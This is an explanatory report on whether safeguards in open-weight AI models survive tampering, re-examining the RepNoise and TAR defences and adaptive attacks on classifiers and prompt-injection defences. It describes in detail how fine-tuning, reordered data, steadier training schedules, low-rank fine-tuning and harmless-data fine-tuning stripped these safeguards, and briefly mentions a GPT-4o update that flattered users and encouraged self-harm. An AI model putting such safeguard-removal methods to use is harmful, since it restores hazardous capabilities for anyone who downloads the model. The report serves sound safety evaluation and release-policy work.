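# False assurance from tamper-resistance claims in decisions to release open-weight AI models

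## Open weights, tampering and what a claim of tamper resistance says

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a protection built into an AI model survives attempts to remove it by altering the model. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. In recent years researchers have published training methods meant to give such models lasting protections, and some have reported that the protections held under attack. Other researchers then broke many of these protections, often within months, using attacks the original researchers had not tried. Nobody can recall released weights, so a developer who released a model because of a mistaken report cannot reverse the decision.

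### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risks, describes a scale of access to models. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, customers can use it through a chatbot or an API, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models open source, but most of their developers do not release the training data or training code.

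There are good reasons to release weights. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model can study one and build on it, outsiders can look for flaws, and users with sensitive data can keep that data on their own machines. The report put the capabilities of leading open-weight models less than a year behind those of the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the lag at only several months.

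A developer that releases a model's weights loses control over everything outside them. Companies usually run a closed model with filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person running a downloaded model can trivially switch such filters off. The developer also can't monitor how the model is used, because requests no longer pass through its servers.

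The clearest loss for a developer that releases a model's weights is the ability to recall the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting platform can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but copies elsewhere still work. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and people who want the flaw will keep using the old version.

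That leaves safeguards in the narrow sense, meaning protections built into the weights themselves, such as trained refusal or missing knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation still operating after release. The remaining risk therefore depends largely on whether that training survives further training by others.

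### Fine-tuning and other tampering

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. The procedure compares the model's output with the wanted output, shifts the weights slightly to narrow the difference, and repeats. Each round is called a step. Most fine-tuning is harmless, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or to a minority language.

Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning can undo this. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which a few steps were enough to remove refusal training. This takes few steps because models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, on trillions of words and word fragments. Refusal training comes afterwards and mainly changes whether the model uses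 that knowledge to answer. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused, which also suggests that refusal training is a shallow change that leaves the model's knowledge intact. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, benign datasets has weakened safety training even when nobody intended it.

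Tampering is any change to a model's weights, or to its activations (the intermediate values it computes while running), that stops a safeguard working. Examples include pruning (deleting parts of the network), steering (shifting the activations) and merging the weights with those of a different model. Tse and colleagues list eight kinds of intervention and report that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range.

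Few people need the skill to do any of this, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download and run. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the model-hosting platform Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, though this count doesn't measure harm. Since anyone can use the modified model once it is published, a safeguard has to hold against the most capable person who tries to remove it.

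### Refusing and not knowing

A built-in safeguard can aim either to make a model refuse to share dangerous knowledge it has or to leave the model without that knowledge. In the second case, an attacker must find the material and train the model on it.

To produce a model without hazardous knowledge, developers can filter hazardous text out of the training data, or they can train the finished model to lose that knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Both kinds of model do badly on ordinary test questions about, for example, dangerous biology, but they can behave very differently under tampering. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, whereas unlearning methods have tended to obscure knowledge without removing it. An unlearned model may therefore appear to lack hazardous knowledge until somebody fine-tunes it, and then recover that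 knowledge about as easily as a model trained to refuse loses its refusals.

Filtering training data has so far held up better than methods applied after training, but it has limits. Casper and colleagues find that it works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It does less for narrow scientific topics, and little for tendencies such as refusal or toxicity, which are not bodies of knowledge. It is not yet known whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on much the same skills. It also does not help when a user supplies the missing information in a document. Developers must commit to filtering before training, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again from scratch.

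The meaning of a test result depends on whether the aim is refusal or ignorance. Researchers usually measure refusal by the share of harmful requests a model answers, and ignorance by the model's score on an exam about hazardous subjects. A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the other.

### The parts of a durability claim

Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. These are very different claims. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical methods can at most make the work onerous. If they are right, no safeguard in open weights is impossible to remove, and an honest durability claim can only be about how hard it is to remove the safeguard.

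A claim about how hard it is to tamper with a model needs to specify the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that each defence for an image classifier needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, either no experiment can contradict the claim that the defence works, or any experiment can.

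Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) restricts the TL-15 test to the door and front face, and has a separate class, TL-15X6, for safes tested on the door and body. According to *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, by the safe manufacturer American Security, two testers work on the safe and the clock runs only while their tools are engaged. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches.

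A durability claim has the same structure, with one part added. The right-hand column below is an invented example.

| Part of the claim | TL-15 safe | A bounded claim about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering allowed | Listed tools, on the door and front face | Fine-tuning of one stated kind, on stated data |
| Attack budget | Two testers, 15 minutes of working time | 500 training steps, five attempts |
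| Measure of harm | Access to the inside | Share of a fixed list of harmful requests answered |
| Level that counts as failure | Open door or six-square-inch hole | More than 10 percent answered |
| Capability the attacker must keep | No counterpart | General test scores within five points of the original |

The last row is there because an attacker gains little from a badly damaged model. If fine-tuning restores answers to harmful questions but leaves the model incoherent, the safeguard has arguably worked. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026), a framework for comparing tamper resistance across models, therefore measures both safety and remaining capability. The framework exists because the field has no standard test. Datasets, metrics and tampering settings vary from paper to paper, so two claims in nearly the same words may describe quite different amounts of protection.

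Carlini and colleagues write robustness as the worst loss an attacker can cause within a given budget, and a durability claim fits the same mould. Let *w* be the weights and *T* the set of all tampering the claim allows within its budget. Let *t(w)* be the weights after one such act of tampering, *H* the measure of harm and *C* the measure of capability. The claim is then:

*H(t(w)) < h* for every *t* in *T* with *C(t(w)) ≥ c*

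where *h* is the failure level and *c* the capability the attacker must keep. The difficulty sits in the word "every". Testers can try only some members of *T*, and the worst result they find is a lower bound on the worst result there is. One success refutes the claim; any number of failed attacks merely supports it. Sampling at random helps very little. Carlini and colleagues give the case of a system that fails once in a billion trials: a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching the failure. An attacker does not sample at random but goes looking for it.

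Some researchers make the more modest claim that a safeguard will survive ordinary fine-tuning by users who mean no harm. Qi and colleagues treat this as an average-case safety problem, distinct from the worst-case security problem of stopping any adversary, and they consider progress on it worthwhile. However, a developer can infer little from such a claim about whether the safeguard would withstand a determined attacker.

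"Resists 500 steps of this fine-tuning" is a narrower claim than "cannot be removed". The narrower claim is testable and may well be true, but it does not establish what happens at 5,000 steps, with other data, or under pruning. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack outside the stated threat model does not count as breaking a defence, because its authors never claimed to stop that attack, though they consider such attacks useful research. That is the right rule for judging a paper, but it is not enough for judging a release, because people who download the model can use attacks outside the threat model.

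The comparison with safes is also weaker here, because a person with a copy of the weights has no deadline. Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful in a guarded building, where a burglar has to finish before someone arrives. Someone who strips a model's safeguards can also share it with any number of users, whereas opening one safe doesn't open others of the same make.

### Adaptive attacks and the order of moves

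*T* includes attacks that nobody has designed yet, so testers need more than a collection of old ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), another study of image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add that such an attacker devotes considerable resources to the attack. Carlini and colleagues consider existing attacks with default settings a poor substitute for adaptive ones, because the designers of those attacks tuned them against earlier defences.

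Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Tests of safes follow the same rule. According to American Security's *UL Rated Safes*, the testers study the drawings and engineering specifications beforehand and take about 20 minutes to plan, advantages a regular burglar would lack. With open weights, the assumption is close to fact because the attacker has the whole model on disk and, where the developer has published the method, a description of the safeguard.

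An attacker can also wait for better methods. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) examines a parallel case, in which people subtly alter their photographs before posting them, hoping to spoil any facial recognition system that trains on the pictures. The system's builders can adapt to the altering tools, which are public, or wait for better recognition methods and apply those to the old photographs. New training techniques defeated the best alterations less than a year after those alterations appeared. The paper argues that this does not lead to an arms race, because a better alteration tool can't protect pictures that have already been collected.

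A developer that has released a model's weights can put a stronger safeguard into its next model, but the copies already downloaded keep the old one. Tests before release cover, at best, the attacks that people can devise by then, and the safeguard also has to withstand attacks devised later.

### False assurance

False assurance is confidence in a decision, such as a release or a regulator's approval, based on a safeguard whose strength the evidence does not establish. The person deciding must have relied on the safeguard, meaning that without it they would have been less confident or chosen differently. The assurance is false even if the safeguard turns out to be strong, because the person trusted it on thin evidence and was right only by luck.

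An honest error in a paper becomes false assurance only when somebody bases a decision on it. Researchers may try too few attacks and wrongly conclude that their method holds, and Carlini and colleagues warn that this is easy to do after months spent building a defence. A correct paper can also lead to false assurance. If a safeguard really does resist 500 steps, and a company releases its model believing that nobody can restore the dangerous knowledge, the company's confidence is still unfounded.

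Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer Z.AI, judged that GLM-5.3 was released without meaningful safeguards against misuse (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Someone who knows that a model is unprotected can decide on the assumption that attackers will have its full capabilities. Trusting a fragile safeguard removes that caution, so it can lead to a worse decision than having no safeguard would.

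The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. A developer who knows that a safeguard fails and advertises it anyway is deceiving people, and those who believe the advertisement may well end up with false assurance. But false assurance can also arise when nobody intends to deceive. For example, a paper states the limits of its claim, a summary leaves them out, and an official who reads only the summary concludes that nobody can remove the safeguard.

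## Two defences re-tested: RepNoise and TAR

In 2024, two research groups published training methods meant to keep a safeguard working after other people fine-tuned the model. Representation Noising (RepNoise) appeared in May and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in August. In December, Qi and colleagues published a re-test of both, which they chose because each paper had defined a threat model and what would count as failure.

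### How RepNoise works

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from the problem that refusal training is shallow. A model that refuses a harmful question still computes the activations a harmful answer would need, and RepNoise targets those activations. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to removing the usable information behind them.

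Training works by lowering a number called the loss. With *w* again standing for the weights, the RepNoise loss is:

*S(w) − β · P(w) + α · N(w)*

*S* is the model's prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's usefulness. *P* is its prediction error on harmful answers. Training raises *P* because of the minus sign, which makes the model worse at producing such answers. *N* measures how far the activations produced by harmful text are from random noise, and training shrinks that distance layer by layer. The constants α and β set how much each part counts.

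The researchers also tried the loss without *N*. That version resisted the weakest attack but failed against stronger ones, apparently because it mostly changed the last layers and left information in the earlier ones. RepNoise itself lost all its protection when the researchers froze the earliest layers during defence training.

The case for *N* rests on a fact of information theory, that whatever a model computes from its activations cannot contain more information about the input than the activations do. If the activations for harmful text were pure noise, the model would have nothing from which to build a harmful answer. This holds for the weights as the defender leaves them, but an attacker changes the weights, which changes the activations. Rosati and colleagues give a theoretical argument that their method also lengthens the training path back to a harmful model, though it relies on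 a simplified approximation of how training moves from one set of weights to another. Only experiments can show whether the information stays gone.

### What RepNoise's authors reported

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. The attacks fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three intensities. A separate program, trained to recognise harmful answers, then scored each of the model's answers from 0 to 1.

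The undefended model's average score rose from 0.05 before any attack to between 0.47 and 0.74 after the six attacks, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 throughout. Qi and colleagues summarise this as the model still refusing over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. That is slightly generous, because an average score is not a count of refusals and some of the averages were a little above 0.10.

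Other results were also encouraging. The defended model lost about one point on general knowledge tests, and users could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks. The researchers also left five kinds of harm, such as crime and violence, out of the defence training and then attacked the model with those same kinds. The score never rose above 0.14.

Rosati and colleagues also reported where RepNoise failed. More intense fine-tuning with more data could defeat it, and so could fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different dataset, even though the questions differed only slightly. They warn in a footnote that RepNoise "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence". Their claim therefore covered only fine-tuning within a range of intensities, on data similar to the defender's.

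### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) had a more ambitious aim. They wanted to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking and prevent an attacker from training it back in. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also from Meta.

They measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a multiple-choice exam. It tests expert knowledge closely related to making weapons rather than how to make them, on the assumption that a model without the related knowledge won't know how to make weapons either. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The undefended model scored about 70 percent on the biology part.

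The first of TAR's two stages scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text. Each word or word fragment gets a fixed random direction, and training turns the model's activations towards it, while a second term in the loss preserves performance on ordinary text. This lowered the biology score to 27 percent, but in a later version of the paper, fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 62 percent on average.

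The second stage hardens the scrambled model by repeatedly attacking it during training. In each round, the procedure runs a short simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps from the current weights and measures the attacker's progress at intervals. It then returns to the weights it had before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would have been less successful, while also correcting for any loss of ordinary ability. The researchers ran 750 rounds for the knowledge safeguards.

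In symbols, TAR looks for the weights *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

*a · E[R(t(w))] + b · K(w)*

In this formula, *t* is an attack drawn from a set *A* of simulated attacks, *t(w)* is the model after that attack, and *E* is the average over attacks drawn from *A*. *R* is low when the attacked model still fails on hazardous text, and *K* is low when the defended model still handles ordinary text well. The coefficients *a* and *b* set the balance between these two aims. Training looks for a starting point from which the simulated attacks fail on average, without ruining the model.

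In the later version of the paper, raising *a* from 1 to 4 cut the average biology score after attack from 39.9 to 35.2 percent, but it also cut the model's score on unrelated subjects from 62.5 to 54.7 percent.

The researchers chose an *R* that rewarded uncertainty, so that after the attack the model would spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all possible next words. In training, this kept the simulated attacker's error high throughout the attack. The more obvious choice, rewarding a higher prediction error, had taught the model to make the error explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered.

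A durability claim of the kind set out earlier covers *every* act of tampering within its budget, whereas TAR's objective lowers an *average* over the attacks in *A*. For biology, *A* held six attacks of 64 steps each. The researchers hoped that resistance to these would carry over to longer and different attacks, and to some extent it did. Training against longer simulated attacks made the model resist for longer in testing.

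An experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues shows how much the choice of *A* matters. An attack that mixed harmless and hazardous training data had broken early versions of TAR. It raised the biology score to 58.7 percent when *A* included no attack of this kind, but to only 29.7 percent when *A* included one. They fairly present this as evidence that developers can patch particular weaknesses, but it also means that a similar weakness can remain if nobody thought of the relevant attack before release.

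### What TAR's authors reported

The first version of the paper tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The biology score stayed near chance under nearly all of them, and the average score after attack was 27.6 percent for chemistry and 29.5 percent for hacking. The abstract described safeguards that adversaries could not remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

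The exceptions were two attacks that used low-rank fine-tuning, a common technique that needs little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Both attacks largely restored the hazardous knowledge. The paper reported the failure and suggested that future work could easily fix it.

Tamirisa and colleagues also applied TAR to refusal, with weaker results. Across five attacks, an average of 63.9 percent of harmful requests got through, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. RepNoise also did poorly in their comparison, at 74.5 percent, but that model was built on the older Llama 2, which makes the figures hard to compare directly.

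### The same attacks, run five times

Qi and colleagues tried to change as little as possible from the original evaluations. They used the models the two teams had released and kept to the same threat models, so they fine-tuned the weights but did not prune or otherwise edit them. They first repeated the teams' attacks with the teams' code.

The original RepNoise code fed the training examples to the attack in a fixed order and always picked the model's most likely answer, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues changed only the order. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the shuffle. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published scores exactly. Those scores fell within the range of the five shuffled runs but were not the worst. At two of the three attack intensities, the worst run left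 the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

TAR's results followed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues repeated three of its biology attacks, each for 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded, with a score of about 45 percent. In the repeat, each attack's best score over five runs was above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score.

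A score above 60 percent on the biology part of the exam cannot come from lucky guessing, even if it is the best of five. That part has 1,273 questions, so a model guessing at random would score within about 2.4 points of 25 percent in roughly 19 cases out of 20. The luck was in the training run, and an attacker who gets a good run keeps the resulting model.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found out why their original test results had looked so good. Widely used software for loading training data had replaced the random seeds they set with a default one, so the test attacks used only data orders that TAR had already been trained against. After correcting the fault, they found the same variation at 1,000 steps that Qi and colleagues had seen.

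### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose one run of an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. All of *k* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If an attack works 30 percent of the time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. In ten tries, the probability is about 97 percent. The 30 percent rate is only an illustration and was not measured on either defence.

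A tester who runs the same attack once has a 70 percent chance of seeing it fail and may report that the safeguard held. That report would be honest, but nearly anyone who spent an afternoon repeating the attack could still break the safeguard. Even five failures in a row are weak evidence, because an attack that succeeds 45 percent of the time would fail five times running about once in twenty. A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works one time in ten.

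Repetition favours the attacker because they lose little when a run fails. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the same weights, nobody is watching, and the attacker can score each result and discard the bad ones. A defence that makes an attack unreliable therefore achieves much less than one that makes it require a lot of resources. Unreliability does add some work, and it might lead a casual user to give up after one try.

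### Small changes to the attack

The original teams had written their own fine-tuning programs. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attacks on RepNoise now consistently made the model as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more consistent and generally more successful.

Qi and colleagues also found flaws in the original RepNoise code. During attacks, it trained the model partly on blank filler, which wasted effort. In addition, about 75 percent of the questions in the final test had already appeared in the data for the defence and the attack. It isn't obvious which side this helped, so they built new datasets that did not overlap and reran the attacks. They saw no significant difference between the model with RepNoise and the model without it.

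Qi and colleagues also examined how TAR worked and used what they learned to design an attack. In the fine-tuning runs that TAR withstood, the attacker's error rose sharply within the first few steps because the weights were changing by far too much at once, which damaged the model before it could learn anything. The researchers therefore changed the fine-tuning schedule so that training began more stably. The spike largely disappeared, and the attack then recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time, using about the same amount of compute as before.

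This is close to a weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues noticed during development and tried to remove by choosing a different *R*. Their measurements during training suggested this had worked, since the simulated attackers stayed confused throughout. The re-test suggests that, against at least some real attacks, the protection still came largely from severe instability at the start of the attacker's training. An attacker can get around it by steadying the start of training, which people routinely do for reasons unrelated to defeating defences.

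Qi and colleagues also confirmed TAR's weakness to low-rank fine-tuning. On a strict reading, this result alone refutes any claim that TAR resists fine-tuning in general, because the TAR paper included low-rank fine-tuning among its attacks. But the paper's main results were averages over all 28 attacks, so two failures had little effect on them.

### A different way of asking

One weakness appeared without any tampering. The standard way to give a model the WMDP exam is to present the bare question and check which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. Tested this way, the first TAR model for biology scored about 25 percent.

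Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the format that Llama 3 uses for conversations, with a marker at the start of the text. The model tended to reply in sentences, so they had people, and separately GPT-4o, read the replies and identify the chosen option. The score rose above 45 percent without any change to the model's weights. Adding only the opening marker to the standard format, and reading off the most likely letter as before, raised the score from 24 to about 40 percent.

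The cause was contamination in the ordinary text used to preserve the model's general abilities. It contained a good deal of biology from the area TAR was meant to suppress, so the training both reinforced and suppressed knowledge of that area. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the text and released a corrected model in October 2024. The corrected model scored near chance in every format Qi and colleagues tried. At the TAR team's request, Qi and colleagues also used it for most of their other tests, including the five-run experiments.

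### Recovery without the missing knowledge

When a model regains hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on hazardous text, it may either have learned the material afresh or have had it in its weights all along. The attacker has to find the material only if the model learned it afresh.

To test whether fine-tuning teaches a model new knowledge or restores access to knowledge already in its weights, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on data that contained nothing on the subject. If the model can answer questions about the subject afterwards, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

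Training a model protected by RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions on three separate tests. This happened whether the examples were ordinary questions and answers or exchanges that taught the model to present itself as an obedient assistant. The examples could not have taught the model the answers, since all 100 were harmless and one of the tests alone has 450 harmful requests in 45 categories.

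Rosati and colleagues had reported the opposite, finding that RepNoise could mitigate both the obedient-assistant attack and another that used harmless data. The two groups may have fine-tuned differently, but an attacker needs only the version that works. The RepNoise paper also reported that the defended model became somewhat easier to attack after fine-tuning on one harmless task, and recommended that others investigate this.

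RepNoise's developers had also offered direct evidence that the information was gone. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful questions from harmless ones using the model's activations, and it did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original. This test measures how easily one kind of classifier can read one distinction, not whether the model still contains the content of harmful answers. The 100 examples indicate that it did.

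Qi and colleagues tested TAR by fine-tuning on the biology text that the defence was designed to preserve, and this too largely restored the score on hazardous biology. The result is harder to interpret than the one for RepNoise, because Tamirisa and colleagues had used a language model to sort their biology passages by whether each concerned cell biology. Some of the material the exam covers could well have ended up in the preserved text.

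Two facts still make fresh learning an unlikely explanation. First, TAR's own training had used this same text, and the hazardous score had stayed near chance. Second, the biology defence had lowered the model's scores on the chemistry and hacking exams as a side effect, and under some settings fine-tuning on biology text restored those scores too, even though biology text does not teach hacking.

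Harmless training does not always undo TAR. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model on economics, its economics score rose by five points, while its hazardous-knowledge score rose only from 28 to 30 percent. A well-meaning user might therefore be able to adapt the model without accidentally removing the safeguard. But the experiment cannot show that the hazardous knowledge is absent, because a model in which it was only suppressed would also pass.

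Both methods seem to fit the wider pattern of unlearning that hides knowledge without deleting it. An attacker needed only the model and some ordinary text to recover the knowledge, not a collection of hazardous biology texts.

### What the defence did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues described a modest loss of general ability. They measured it mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which the defended models lost about ten points. Qi and colleagues used a wider range of tests. When a model's score depended on the question format, they tried two formats and reported the better score.

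| Test (scores in percent) | No defence | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

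The defended models had largely lost the ability to do school mathematics, and their replies were often strings of unrelated words and symbols. MMLU hardly registers this kind of damage because the tester only compares the probabilities the model assigns to four letters, and a model can rank those sensibly even if it can't write a paragraph.

In the last two rows, which concern safety, a higher score is worse. The TAR models answered general harmful requests more often than the original model did. Qi and colleagues suspect that the additional training made the model partly forget its earlier refusal training. A developer who adopted TAR to keep biological knowledge out of reach would therefore have weakened another safeguard, and might not have noticed without testing for it.

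Cleaning the data also made the model worse at basic biology. Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 simple questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the replies by their perplexity, which is low when another language model can easily predict the text and high when the text is garbled. The original model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the corrected one 16.4. The corrected model no longer produced hazardous biology when the format changed, but it often couldn't answer basic questions, such as one about enzymes.

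These results bear on the claim of resistance as well as on usefulness. As Tamirisa and colleagues observe, a developer could protect any model perfectly by replacing its weights with noise, but the model would be useless. They also found that the attacks TAR withstood tended to leave the attacked model with poor general abilities. That counts in the defence's favour, but fine-tuning could also ruin an honest user's model if the data happen to include text resembling what TAR suppresses.

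### What the authors disclosed and what they changed

Both teams were open about the weaknesses of their methods. Rosati and colleagues called for stronger attacks that imitate the worst case. Tamirisa and colleagues published the low-rank failures and wrote that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance. Both teams released their models and code, which made the re-test much easier. They also corresponded with Qi and colleagues, who wanted to be sure they had reproduced the methods correctly and thanked members of both teams in the published paper.

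But the stated limits do not account for all of the failures. Although Rosati and colleagues had warned about more intense attacks and unfamiliar data, RepNoise also failed at the original intensities and on the original data when the examples came in a different order. TAR failed at 1,000 steps, although its authors had claimed resistance to as many as 5,000. These failures contradict the original claims, because the attacks were within the range each claim covered.

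The TAR team then revised its paper. The later version tests the biology model against 26 attacks of 500 steps each, instead of 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Each result is an average over three random seeds, which is better than a single run, although an attacker would keep the best of the three. The average biology score after attack is 35.2 percent, ten points above chance and about half the undefended score. An appendix describes the contaminated data and the fault with the seeds, and credits Qi and colleagues with finding the variation between runs.

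The abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) changed along with the tests. The first version said that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and called tamper resistance "a tractable problem". The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations says "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning" and that "progress on tamper-resistance is possible".

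The narrower claim may well be true for many kinds of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance at 500 steps was consistent across shuffles for nearly all their attacks, and the re-test, which ran for 1,000 steps, does not contradict this. A safeguard that reliably survives 500 steps is better than ordinary refusal training, which a handful of steps can remove. But the difference between 500 steps and 1,000 offers little protection, because someone who already has the weights and the equipment only needs to run the same program for twice as long.

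Both versions of the abstract contain the same sentence saying that the method greatly improves tamper resistance "while preserving benign capabilities". By the time of the conference, however, Qi and colleagues had published results showing that the mathematics score fell from 74.4 to 4.8.

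## How quickly durability claims have been reversed, and what has held

What happened to RepNoise and TAR is familiar from research on image classifiers. For about a decade, researchers in that field have published defences and others have broken them, often with attacks that the original teams could have tried themselves.

### Earlier defences for classifiers and chatbots

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. An altered photograph of a dog may look the same to a person, but the classifier labels it a truck. The attacker starts from an image *x* and looks for a change *δ*, no larger than a limit *ε*, that makes the classifier's error *L(x + δ)* as large as possible. The attacker usually does this by computing the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the error fastest, then taking a small step that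 way and repeating.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of them spoiled the gradient that an attacker uses to search for adversarial examples, so the search failed even though the examples still existed. Some included a computation that has no gradient, some added randomness, and some chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues worked around these problems and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part. TAR's disruption of the attacker's first training steps was a similar weakness.

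The other two defences used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Attacks on the better-known one reduced its accuracy to 47 percent, but this did not contradict its developers' claims. They had already run every check for a spoiled gradient that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke every one, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended classifier. They needed no new techniques, because defenders had commonly reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their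 own method. A statement that a defence was tested against adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence that it is durable.

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences meant to stop language models from obeying malicious prompts, and broke all of them, fully or substantially. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences mark or repeat the user's instructions to keep the model following them. Attacks from a standard fixed set succeeded against these as rarely as 1 percent of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers also held an online contest in which over 500 people looked for attacks by hand, and the contestants succeeded in every scenario.

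Together the three studies tested 34 defences and broke 32, at least in part. This proportion can't be generalised to all defences, because the researchers chose which ones to attack. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, picked papers that illustrated distinct ideas, though they reported on every defence they picked. The studies also tested all 34 defences against attackers who could change only the input, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights can change the model as well.

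### From claim to failure, in months

Fewer people have re-tested defences against changes to the weights. The table below gives four cases. It shows the number of months as a range where only a paper's year is known.

| Defence | Claim published | Failure published | Months between | What succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 2024 | 2024 | Under 12 | Fine-tuning |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024 | 7 | The original attacks with the examples reordered; harmless fine-tuning |
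| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 | The original attacks repeated; a steadier form of fine-tuning |
| SEAM | 2025 | May 2026 | 5 to 16 | Attacks without any training |

RMU, an unlearning method published with the WMDP exam, became a common target. Nasr and colleagues list six papers from 2024 that broke various unlearning methods. Tamirisa and colleagues said that one reason they developed TAR was that fine-tuning could easily undo unlearning. RMU fits the table loosely, because it was designed to remove knowledge and not specifically to withstand an attacker who trains the model further.

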